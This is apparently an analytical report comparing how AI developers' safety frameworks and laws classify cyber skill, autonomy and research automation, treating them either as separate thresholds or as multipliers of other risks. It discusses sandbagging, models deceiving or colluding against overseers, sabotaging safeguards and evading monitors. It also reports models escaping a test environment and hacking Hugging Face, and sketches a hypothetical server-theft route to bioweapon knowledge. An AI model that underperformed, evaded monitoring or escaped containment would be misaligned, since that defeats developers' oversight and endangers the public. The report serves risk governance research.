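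Suppose a developer has thresholds for biology, cyber skill and autonomy, and a new model falls below all three. Someone wants to use it to make a biological weapon. The model lacks a necessary piece of information, which is stored on a small research group's poorly protected server. The model's test results might compare with what this hypothetical route requires as follows.

| Capability | What the test asks | Result | What the route needs |
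| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber skill | Can the model break into well-defended targets unaided? | No | Breaking into one badly defended server |
| Biology | Can the model give a novice meaningful help from its own knowledge? | No | Giving that help once it has the stolen information |
| Autonomy | Can the model work unattended for two weeks? | No | Working for two days at a time, with a person restarting it |

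The model can still do its part of the route even though every test result is correct. The developer set each threshold at the level of ability that would cause a catastrophe in that domain. Breaking into a small research group's server is not a cyber catastrophe, and it matters only because of what the model does next.

Better tests within each domain would help somewhat. The biology team could give the model tools and let it work as an agent. But the team would be very unlikely to let it hack a real server to look for information, so even that test could miss this route. Someone has to think of the whole route before building a test for it, probably with a mock server and harmless stand-in data.

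Wisakanto and colleagues propose a systematic way to look for such routes. They separate an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access from the parts of society where harm occurs. Assessors take these factors in pairs and ask whether each pair opens a new path to harm, enlarges an existing one or changes its character. They also work forwards from abilities to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the abilities that would cause them. In another exercise, they raise one ability to the highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed and see what becomes possible, which is close to asking how much that ability multiplies other risks.

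Ten factors make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the work grows quickly. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination. The server route needs three abilities at once, so an assessor who checked only pairs might miss it.

### How nuclear engineers model a shared system

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks a possible disaster into smaller events and estimates the probability of each. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Engineers draw event trees, which start from an accident, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also draw fault trees, which start from a failure, such as a cooling system that delivers no water,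 and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Electrical power makes this harder. Many of the pumps, valves and instruments that cool a reactor need electricity, though the power supply does no cooling itself. Engineers call it a support system and usually build one fault tree for it, which goes down to individual circuit breakers and backup generators. Wherever another system's fault tree includes "no power at this pump", they link that event to the power tree. When they solve the linked trees together, a power failure is the same event everywhere it appears.

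A hypothetical reactor shows why the link matters. It has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone. Each pump has a 1% chance of breaking down, and their shared power supply has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the engineers included the power failure separately in each pump's analysis, they would estimate a failure probability of about 1.1% for each pump. Treating the pumps as independent, they would multiply these probabilities and conclude that both fail about 0.012% of the time. But a single power failure stops both pumps, so the cooling actually fails about 0.11% of the time, roughly nine times as often as they calculated.

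The way safety analysts treat electrical power is probably the best template for the multiplier view. Electrical power isn't a type of accident, but specialists study it once, in detail, and every analysis that depends on power, such as a pump's, uses their result. A developer could do the same with autonomy. One team would measure how long and how reliably a model works alone, and the biology and cyber teams would build the result into their own estimates. Autonomy would then still have its own tests while being treated as a multiplier.

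The template fits shared safeguards especially well. If a developer's three layers of protection against biological misuse all depend on the same monitoring system, a model that disables that system removes all three at once. Multiplying the layers' small failure probabilities would then give far too low an estimate, as it did with the pumps.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents a small version for AI, made up of nine risk models of different cyberattacks. Each includes an AI model's score on a set of hacking tests. The estimated chance of success at many of the attack's steps depends on that score, and the estimated number of attackers and the damage can too. When the score goes up, the linked estimates change together, which captures some of the correlation that a simple product would miss. But the tests did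 not cover some necessary skills, such as tricking people into giving up their passwords. And because all nine risk models concern cyberattacks, the researchers did not have to decide how a score on hacking tests should change an estimate for biology.

Extending the method across domains would be much harder. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and then combine the parts' failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Unlike a circuit breaker, an AI system can also find routes to harm that the analysts left out. Autonomy is also harder to model than a pump's power supply, which is either sufficient or not, because autonomy comes in degrees and kinds. A model that works for a week on software might fail after an hour in a laboratory, so the biology team couldn't simply reuse the autonomy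 team's figure.

The teams would also need to describe attacks in compatible ways. Murray and Quarks's group based their cybersecurity risk models on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for CBRN weapons or loss of control, and they treat sharing components between risk models as an open question.

Research automation has an additional problem, because each model helps to build the next, which makes a loop. Reactor engineers sometimes meet loops too, such as when a backup generator needs cooling water from a pump that runs on the generator's own electricity. They can usually break such a loop by assuming that one machine starts first. But in AI research the loop is the main thing a risk model would need to capture, and the standard form of the network that Murray and Quarks's group used can't represent loops directly.

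### Double counting

Critics of the multiplier view worry that it counts the same harm several times. This can happen when a developer uses autonomy as a multiplier and also gives it a separate total. For example, if the biology team raises its estimate because models are more autonomous, and an autonomy team includes AI-run biological attacks in its own total, both teams count the same deaths. A developer can avoid this by counting each harm only in the domain where the damage occurs, and using the autonomy result only to adjust those estimates.

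Double counting can also happen within a single route. Murray and Barrett's group avoid adding a step if it would fail for the same reasons as an earlier one. In the cyber risk models, the researchers sometimes left out "defence evasion" or assumed it always succeeded, because the estimates for other steps already included the chance of getting caught.

Attributing the added harm to each capability is more difficult. As an invented example, suppose a domain has an expected harm of 4 units, autonomy and cyber skill each raise it by half, and the two effects multiply. Either capability alone brings the total to 6, an increase of 2. Together they bring it to 9, an increase of 5, so one unit exists only because both are present. Removing either capability alone from the finished model would reduce expected harm by 3 units. Those two reductions sum to 6, more than the 5 units the capabilities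 added together.

The total increase is 5 however the developer divides it, so the ambiguity has little effect on the decision whether to release the model. It could cause problems, though, if two teams' budgets depended on their shares. One standard solution, the Shapley value, averages each capability's contribution over the orders in which they could be added, and gives each 2.5.

### Deciding when to act

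A more serious objection is that a multiplier sets no threshold for action. If autonomy raises the risk in three domains by half, each might stay just under its own limit, so no team has a reason to object even though the total risk has risen a lot. A separate threshold for autonomy would at least force a decision.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk they would accept, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. A developer following this advice could use multipliers when setting its thresholds and still have a clear trigger afterwards.

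The four-step route shows how this might work. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and that two steps depend on autonomy and two on biological knowledge. If each autonomy step succeeds half the time, each knowledge step can succeed up to about 63% of the time within that limit. If each autonomy step succeeds 90% of the time, that figure falls to about 35%. The developer could announce in advance that its biology threshold will drop by that amount when a model's autonomy passes a certain level. This rule would be as binding as a fixed threshold, but stricter for more autonomous models.

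A threshold that moves with an estimate would also be harder for outsiders to check. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and a moving threshold gives them another number to skew.

A sliding threshold for biology also doesn't solve the problem of three domains each staying just under its limit. A developer would need a limit on total risk across the domains, measured in the same units. Anterola and colleagues show that such a limit is still far off. Their figures for cyber risk are only illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical threshold.

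Treating a capability as a multiplier can at least help a developer decide where to act. Murray and Barrett's group point out that if one ability opens many routes to harm, safeguards can focus on that ability. For example, a developer could limit how long its agents run without a person's approval, which would reduce risk in every domain where long unattended work matters. For loss of control, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends focusing on where an AI system operates, what it can access and what it has permission to do, because researchers know too little about which capabilities lead to that outcome.

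Some harms may be so bad that nobody should weigh them as part of a total risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues for firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for other events. A developer could follow this approach by forbidding any model that can disable its own monitoring, and still treat the same cyber skill as a multiplier of biological risk.

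### Measuring a multiplier

The numbers so far are invented, and real ones are hard to get. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would affect a ransomware attack, their answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance that a step would succeed. This is a difficulty for the multiplier view, because replacing human labour adds to risk largely by increasing the number of attempts. Murray and Quarks's group, which ran the exercise, advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

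The estimates are also hard to check because the catastrophes haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in the assumptions can produce very different results. A risk model that includes every interaction needs an estimate for each, and the added uncertainty may outweigh the gain in realism. Ziosi and colleagues worry that numerical scores also give a false sense of precision.

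Defenders of the approach can reply that a developer doesn't always need an exact estimate of harm. Two risk models might give very different estimates of annual damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Separate thresholds involve uncertainty too. Anyone who decides that an AI model becomes dangerous when it can work alone for two weeks is guessing how much harm would follow, and may never have to write that guess down.

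That reply is fair, but people have to make the guess only when they set or revise a threshold. With the multiplier approach, they have to make a new estimate for every model in every domain, and quickly if models arrive every few weeks. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop already thought that risk modelling and AI evaluation had too few resources to keep up.

Anterola and colleagues faced the measurement problem with research automation. They start from the multiplier view, saying that automated AI research has no single path to harm but could make other risks worse, including loss of control and the concentration of power. They give research automation its own threshold, based on the pace of AI progress, rather than trying to calculate how much worse it would make those risks. A developer would measure how fast AI is improving, establish the normal trend, and check whether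 a new model breaks it. The developer can do this without knowing which disaster faster research would lead to, or how much it would raise the risk.

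## How companies and lawmakers have classified the three capabilities since 2023

Several companies now give research automation its own threshold, much as Anterola and colleagues propose, but only after three years of changing how they classified the capabilities. In the earliest frameworks, autonomy usually had its own threshold, and OpenAI counted AI research as part of autonomy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since removed or weakened the autonomy threshold, while AI research has become more prominent. The classification of cyber skill has changed less because most developers already considered cyberattacks a harm domain, although Anthropic did not give cyber skill a formal threshold.

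### OpenAI splits up "model autonomy"

Under its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It justified the autonomy category partly on the grounds that autonomy could make other risks worse. People could use an autonomous model for large-scale misuse, and the model could adapt when someone tried to shut the operation down. A model would also need autonomy to improve itself or to escape with its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

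The category was broad. A model was rated high if it could do open-ended, unfamiliar machine learning work in a company's own code, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It was rated critical if it could survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights despite current security, or do AI research with no human involved. Two models could therefore get the same rating for very different reasons, and a security team couldn't tell from the rating whether to prepare for an escape or for runaway research.

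In April 2025, OpenAI split the category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, and made only self-improvement a Tracked Category. It also changed what a high rating meant. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to medium or lower in every category. In version 2, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, which it said had played no part in its operations. It could now release a model rated High once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI noted in its change log that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

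OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its High rating for self-improvement. The 2023 definition of high autonomy was different, but a model that useful for research might well have met it. If it had, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards brought the risk down to medium, which is hard when customers are paying for the same ability that creates the risk.

### What a Research Category is for

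OpenAI's Research Categories include both immature threats and abilities that matter only because they could undermine the safeguards against other risks. Sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use, does no direct harm. But suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions about pathogens correctly in a test and could answer 70% in real use. A biology team that believes the 40% may leave out safeguards the model needs. OpenAI proposes either testing in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound for the score.

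OpenAI treats "undermining safeguards" similarly. This category covers a model that deceives people, colludes with the AI systems overseeing it, or plants weaknesses in the code of its own safeguards. If such a model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, the case for its safeguards in that category must remain valid despite this behaviour. The extra misalignment report for long-range autonomy is similar, so for three of the five Research Categories OpenAI plans to adjust the assessment of some other risk. This is the multiplier approach, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. The plan is tentative, since OpenAI lists these responses under the heading "Potential response".

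The remaining two categories, autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological weapons, have little to do with multiplying other risks. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the secondary list because much of the necessary expertise is classified and developers can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI doesn't consider nuclear weapons a minor danger, so a category's place on the list doesn't mean its possible harm is small.

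OpenAI's list combines immature threats with multipliers, which makes it hard to tell what would count as progress. Better tests could turn replication into a Tracked Category, but sandbagging would still cause no direct harm however well OpenAI measured it. Long-range autonomy, as OpenAI defines it, would also cause no direct harm, yet the company left open the possibility that it would one day become a Tracked Category. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't decided whether autonomy was a threat it didn't yet understand or a multiplier it understood fairly well.

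Cyber skill remained a separate category throughout, but the 2025 version added a disputed clause about models that combine it with long-range autonomy. The clause treated autonomy as a multiplier of cyber risk, within what had been the most settled category.

### A second OpenAI framework, with different categories

OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the two documents sort risks differently. The newer one has four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm.

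Manipulation returned a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework for not meeting the definition of severe harm. The company doesn't seem to have changed its mind about the danger, since it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It probably included manipulation because the EU's list of risks does, and a framework written for regulators has to follow their list.

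For cyber offence and CBRN, OpenAI reused the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as the second and third of three tiers. It wrote new tiers for loss of control:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It shows deception only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily.
- At tier 2, it is about as useful as an expert on long, complex tasks. It can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning.
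- At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for extended periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out attempts to evade human control.

These tiers recombine much of what OpenAI had separated in 2025. Their descriptions and examples include long autonomous work, deliberate underperformance, sabotage and acquiring resources. A model may improve at some of these before others. For example, it could work as well as an expert for days but still be bad at hiding what it was doing, and the descriptions don't make clear whether that would be tier 1 or tier 2.

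The loss-of-control tiers also contain no measure of the pace of research, although OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement depends partly on how quickly one generation of models follows another. A model could behave honestly and still speed up research enough to overwhelm the company's oversight. OpenAI would still have to catch that case through the Preparedness Framework. The company regards the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

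### The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it needed a broader approach than its existing Preparedness Framework. The company said it would "evolve" the framework, while Constantin called the change a rewrite. OpenAI wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to account for the environments in which future models would operate.

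The rules that OpenAI introduced that month already depended less on risk categories. OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether or not the model had reached a biology or cyber threshold. OpenAI still used a cyber criterion for the strictest isolation from other systems, which it applied to work involving Astra or cyber models.

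On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was "working on a framework to codify these practices", so the rewrite was not yet finished.

The fullest account so far is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI organises its safeguards by stage, from research to internal deployment and then external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. At every stage OpenAI combines four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, systems that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response.

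During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet depend on alignment alone to prevent harm. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Isolation offers less protection then, so alignment matters more. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past coding sessions to see how the model behaves. It also installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it uses in public deployment.

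Autonomy has no threshold, but it affects nearly all of this. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gives three reasons for its strict controls on research. The models may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes use far larger setups than the public would, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes mathematics problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. The last two reasons concern unsupervised work, but the controls apply because of where the model is, regardless of its score on an autonomy test.

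Organising safeguards by stage has an advantage over both approaches in this dispute because it requires less advance knowledge of how a disaster would happen. An isolated model can't easily reach a power grid or an outside laboratory, even if nobody thought to test for either route. But a developer can't tell from the stage when a capability has become too dangerous to build at all. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence for safety falls short, and it still needs some measure of capability to decide how strong that evidence should be.

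In November, OpenAI still classified GPT-6.2 Astra using its 2025 Tracked Categories. In a list of policy goals, the company also promised to advocate compatible international approaches for "determining when and how development should slow or stop", which implies that it doesn't expect to answer that question alone.

### Google DeepMind moves towards cross-cutting risk

Google DeepMind published version 1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set thresholds, called "critical capability levels", in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. The autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The cybersecurity domain had one level for fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for helping an amateur carry out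 severe attacks. Autonomy was therefore a separate domain and also part of the cybersecurity domain.

A model reached the lower of the two research levels if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading lab, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the higher level if it could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

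In version 2, released in February 2025, DeepMind dropped the separate autonomy domain and added a section on deceptive alignment, which covers models that might deliberately undermine human control. The new levels measured "instrumental reasoning", and DeepMind's concern was whether a model had enough situational awareness and stealth to get around the people overseeing it. DeepMindDeepMind's focus thus shifted from whether a model could sustain itself outside the company to whether it could defeat oversight inside the company, which it could do without renting servers.

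Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept CBRN weapons and cyberattacks under misuse and added harmful manipulation. It made machine learning research a separate group of thresholds, next to an exploratory section on misalignment. A model reached the acceleration level if people had used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reached the automation level if it could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

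DeepMind treated research ability separately because it creates both kinds of risk. Someone could steal or misuse a model with that ability. The model could also act without direction, and developers would probably build it into their own research process, where it would have many chances to do damage. DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models.

In version 3.1, released in April 2026, DeepMind went further and merged machine learning research with misalignment into what it called a cross-cutting risk factor. It kept cyber skill under misuse and made agency, its word for a model's ability to act on its own, something to assess in every domain. Of the large developers, DeepMind has probably come closest to openly adopting the multiplier view.

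The merger makes sense if the worst outcome of automated research is that people lose control of what it produces, but less so if the worry is that a hostile government steals a perfectly obedient research model and uses it to catch up. Keeping cyber skill under misuse also leaves a gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without any malicious user, so a test that measures only how much a model helps attackers would have missed the danger. DeepMind would have to catch such a case through its work on misalignment, so the people doing that work need to know how good the model is at hacking.

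### Anthropic replaces autonomy with AI research

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. To test for replication, Anthropic listed practical tasks and required level 3 safeguards for a model that succeeded at half of them.

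The same document's early ideas for level 4 described AI research as a multiplier of other risks. Anthropic was worried about a model whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme, making it much more likely to build something that met one of the other level 4 criteria within a given time.

Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, changed replication from a threshold to a "checkpoint". A model reached the checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it required only more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. The same version gave AI research a formal threshold, so autonomy became an early warning of research automation.

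In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two with version 2.1:

- AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely.
- AI R&D-5 is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure of progress that combines computing power with better algorithms.

Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that effective computing power grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

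A model at the lower threshold needed stronger security against theft. Anthropic also had to make an affirmative case that it had identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level. OpenAI's self-improvement category requires only security controls at High. Both companies gave research automation its own category, but with quite different levels of protection.

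In version 2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability under investigation, describing models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. It promised to consult experts, run tests and consider limiting who could use the most capable models, but it set no formal threshold and required no safeguards. A model with the hacking ability that OpenAI later found in Astra would therefore not have triggered any mandatory cyber safeguards at Anthropic, though the company could still have decided to restrict it at the time.

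Anthropic replaced much of this structure with version 3 in February 2026, and had updated the policy to 3.3 by May. The threats in version 3.0 included known biological and chemical weapons, novel biological and chemical weapons, "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and automated research in key domains. That version still had no separate threshold for cyber operations.

The sabotage threat now covers most of what used to be classed as autonomy. It concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to work towards a goal and conceal what they do. Reliance and access are features of how a model is deployed, not abilities of the model, so a developer could create this threat by giving last year's model more permissions, and a test of the model alone would show no change. OpenAI's division by stage responds to the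 same problem.

Anthropic has broadened its research automation category. It now covers AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in any field where rapid progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as AI or weapons development. Because a system might qualify without improving any AI model, the category is more than a multiplier for the other threats on Anthropic's list.

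### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other companies have mostly chosen from the same options. In a 2025 version of its comparison, METR counted nine frameworks with capability thresholds, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It noted that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular domains more than catastrophes alone.

In its 2025 framework, Meta started with specific catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and asked whether a model would uniquely enable them. Autonomy matters in that example because the attack is automated. An outcome-based framework can account for multipliers in this way, provided that it lists the right outcomes. OpenAI says its five criteria for Tracked Categories drew partly on Meta's work, but OpenAI applied the criteria to capabilities.

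Microsoft's autonomy category, which includes AI research, is close to the one OpenAI had in 2023. Amazon has separate thresholds for cyber operations and automated AI research. It considers automated research a severe risk because the resulting models could speed up the development of weapons and new hacking methods, so this threshold in effect covers a multiplier of other risks.

xAI used two broad headings in its 2025 framework, malicious use and loss of control. It differs most in what it measures. METR notes its heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, and for loss of control xAI chose tests of a model's behaviour, such as how often it lies under pressure. A low rate of lying is reassuring, but it says little about how much damage the model could do on the occasions when it does lie. The approach leaves no obvious place for research automation, since an honest model can speed up research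 as much as a dishonest one.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

How companies classify these capabilities matters more now that governments have begun to use their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable and build them into reporting requirements. A company can change its own categories at any time, but it has to cover whatever the law counts as a risk.

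The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow the code must always consider four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code separately lists sources of systemic risk, including capabilities, tendencies such as deception, and circumstances such as the model's access to tools.

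The Code lists offensive cyber capability as a source of risk and cyber offence as a risk. The two entries are distinct because the ability is the source and the damage is the risk. The Code treats CBRN and manipulation the same way. This is useful for cyber skill because a developer can count one source towards several risks. If a model's hacking ability would help it escape its developer's control, the developer can include that ability in its assessments of both loss of control and cyber offence.

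In the Code, autonomy and the automation of AI research appear only as sources of risk. They lead most directly to loss of control, and the Code's description of that risk includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models. A developer could also count either capability towards biological or cyber risk. The Code therefore comes close to treating both capabilities as multipliers of other risks, with harm that autonomy causes directly falling under loss of control. The drawback is that neither capability has automatic consequences. Each developer sets its own risk tiers, so two companies could weigh the same model's autonomy very differently.

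OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the Code closely, covering the same four risks and defining cyber offence and loss of control in very similar terms. This explains why OpenAI moved self-improvement under loss of control in that framework but not in its Preparedness Framework.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, builds autonomy into the definition of some harms. The law covers catastrophic risks in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing at least one of the following:

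- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The condition about oversight applies to cyberattacks but not to weapons. Suppose a model helps a criminal gang shut down a hospital network and more than 50 patients die. The attack seems to fit the definition if the gang gives the model a target and leaves it to work, but not if the gang directs it closely throughout. The harm is the same either way, so the condition makes more sense as a way to single out what is new about AI than as a measure of harm. The condition also means a developer can't fully assess cyber risk under the law without some measure of how far the model can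 work alone.

The law doesn't list AI research automation as a harm, so a developer would have to account for it through its effect on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, as under the EU Code. Under both sets of rules, a company can still give research automation its own threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

| Framework | Offensive cyber capability | Agentic autonomy | AI research automation |
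| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Own category | Own category | Part of model autonomy |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Tracked Category | Two Research Categories: long-range autonomy and replication | Tracked Category, called self-improvement |
| OpenAI, governance framework, 2026 | Own risk category | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Google DeepMind 1, 2024 | Own domain | Own domain | Own domain |
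| Google DeepMind 2, 2025 | Own thresholds | No separate domain; new levels for instrumental reasoning | Own thresholds |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, 2025 | Threshold under misuse | Partly covered by misalignment | Own group of thresholds |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, 2026 | Under misuse | Assessed in every domain | Merged with misalignment; cross-cutting risk factor |
| Anthropic 1, 2023 | No separate threshold | Threshold for early signs of replication | Early idea for a level 4 criterion |
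| Anthropic 2 and 2.1, 2024–25 | Under investigation, with no formal threshold | Checkpoint that leads to more testing | One threshold, later split into two |
| Anthropic 3.0, 2026 | No separate threshold | Part of the sabotage threat | Own threat, extended to other key fields |
| Meta, 2025 | Harm domain defined by outcomes | Considered within outcomes | Enabling capability |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Own category | Own category | Part of autonomy |
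| Amazon, 2025 | Own threshold | No separate threshold | Own threshold, justified by its effect on other risks |
| xAI, 2025 | Under malicious use | Partly covered by loss of control | No separate threshold |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Both a systemic risk and a source of risk | Source of risk | Source of risk |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Harm, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Condition in the definition of some harms | Not listed |

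## Rules that apply when cyber skill and autonomy occur together

The disputed clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a combined trigger, a rule that requires a safeguard only when two capabilities are both present. Under such a rule, cyber skill keeps its own threshold, tests and protections against malicious users. Autonomy has no threshold, but it determines whether a model that has crossed the cyber threshold also needs protections against misalignment. This is a third position in the dispute, because cyber skill remains a category and autonomy changes its requirements.

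The clause became controversial in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it to explain why a new coding model didn't need the extra protections. Five months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in much the way the clause describes.

### Why the combination matters

The best argument for a combined trigger is that some harms require both abilities. Suppose a model is excellent at finding software flaws but loses track of its task after an hour. It might find a hole in its sandbox, but it would struggle to escape, stay hidden and sabotage research for weeks. Another model can run office projects for a week but can't hack, so it has no way past the controls. Protecting against this kind of escape costs money and achieves little when a model has only one of the two abilities.

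OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Monitors also raise false alarms, and strict isolation slows research. A company that had to accept these burdens for every model with cyber skill might be tempted to decide that its models fall below the cyber threshold, so a narrower rule could be easier to follow.

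A combined trigger also requires someone to decide whether the model is autonomous enough to meet it, and that decision determines which safeguards apply. Autonomy has no such definite effect when it is one unweighted factor in a risk estimate. The combined trigger has this advantage only if the company can measure autonomy well enough to make the decision.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

Three passages in the framework are relevant to the question. Two are in the same row of the table that sets out the High level for cyber skill, one in the risks column and the other in the safeguards column. The third is in the Research Categories table.

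| Passage | What it covers | Is long-range autonomy a condition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks at High cyber capability | A model that gets past sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's handling of all other risks | Yes: "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" |
| Safeguards at High cyber capability | Protections against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, as well as security controls and protections against misuse | No such condition |
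| Research Category for long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category | Presumably, since the entry is about models with this ability |

A reader could pair each safeguard with a risk in the neighbouring column. The protections against misalignment would then address the risk of a model getting past OpenAI's controls, and would apply only under the same condition as that risk. Or they could read the safeguard column as a list of what every model at High needs. OpenAI put conditions in that column, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", but autonomy isn't one of them.

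The Research Category entry doesn't settle which reading is right. It could be the combined trigger that OpenAI had in mind. But it also covers biology and self-improvement, where the High level doesn't otherwise require protections against misalignment, so it would have a purpose even if High cyber skill always required those protections. The stricter reading seems more natural, because a company that wants to limit a duty normally puts the limit where it states the duty, but OpenAI's reading is still possible.

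OpenAI's definitions of High cyber capability and long-range autonomy overlap. One route to High is automating whole cyber operations, and OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy is carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. A model that reaches High by that route already has most of what long-range autonomy requires. Only the other route, automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, clearly leaves open whether the model has long-range autonomy.

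The problem mostly disappears at the Critical level, where OpenAI doesn't need a separate test for autonomy because both definitions of the level already require the model to act with little or no human direction.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any large internal deployment of a High cyber model needed the extra safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this clearer in future versions.

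The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explained that the dispute concerned the law as well as the framework's wording. Since January, SB 53 had required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. Violations could lead to fines in the millions of dollars.

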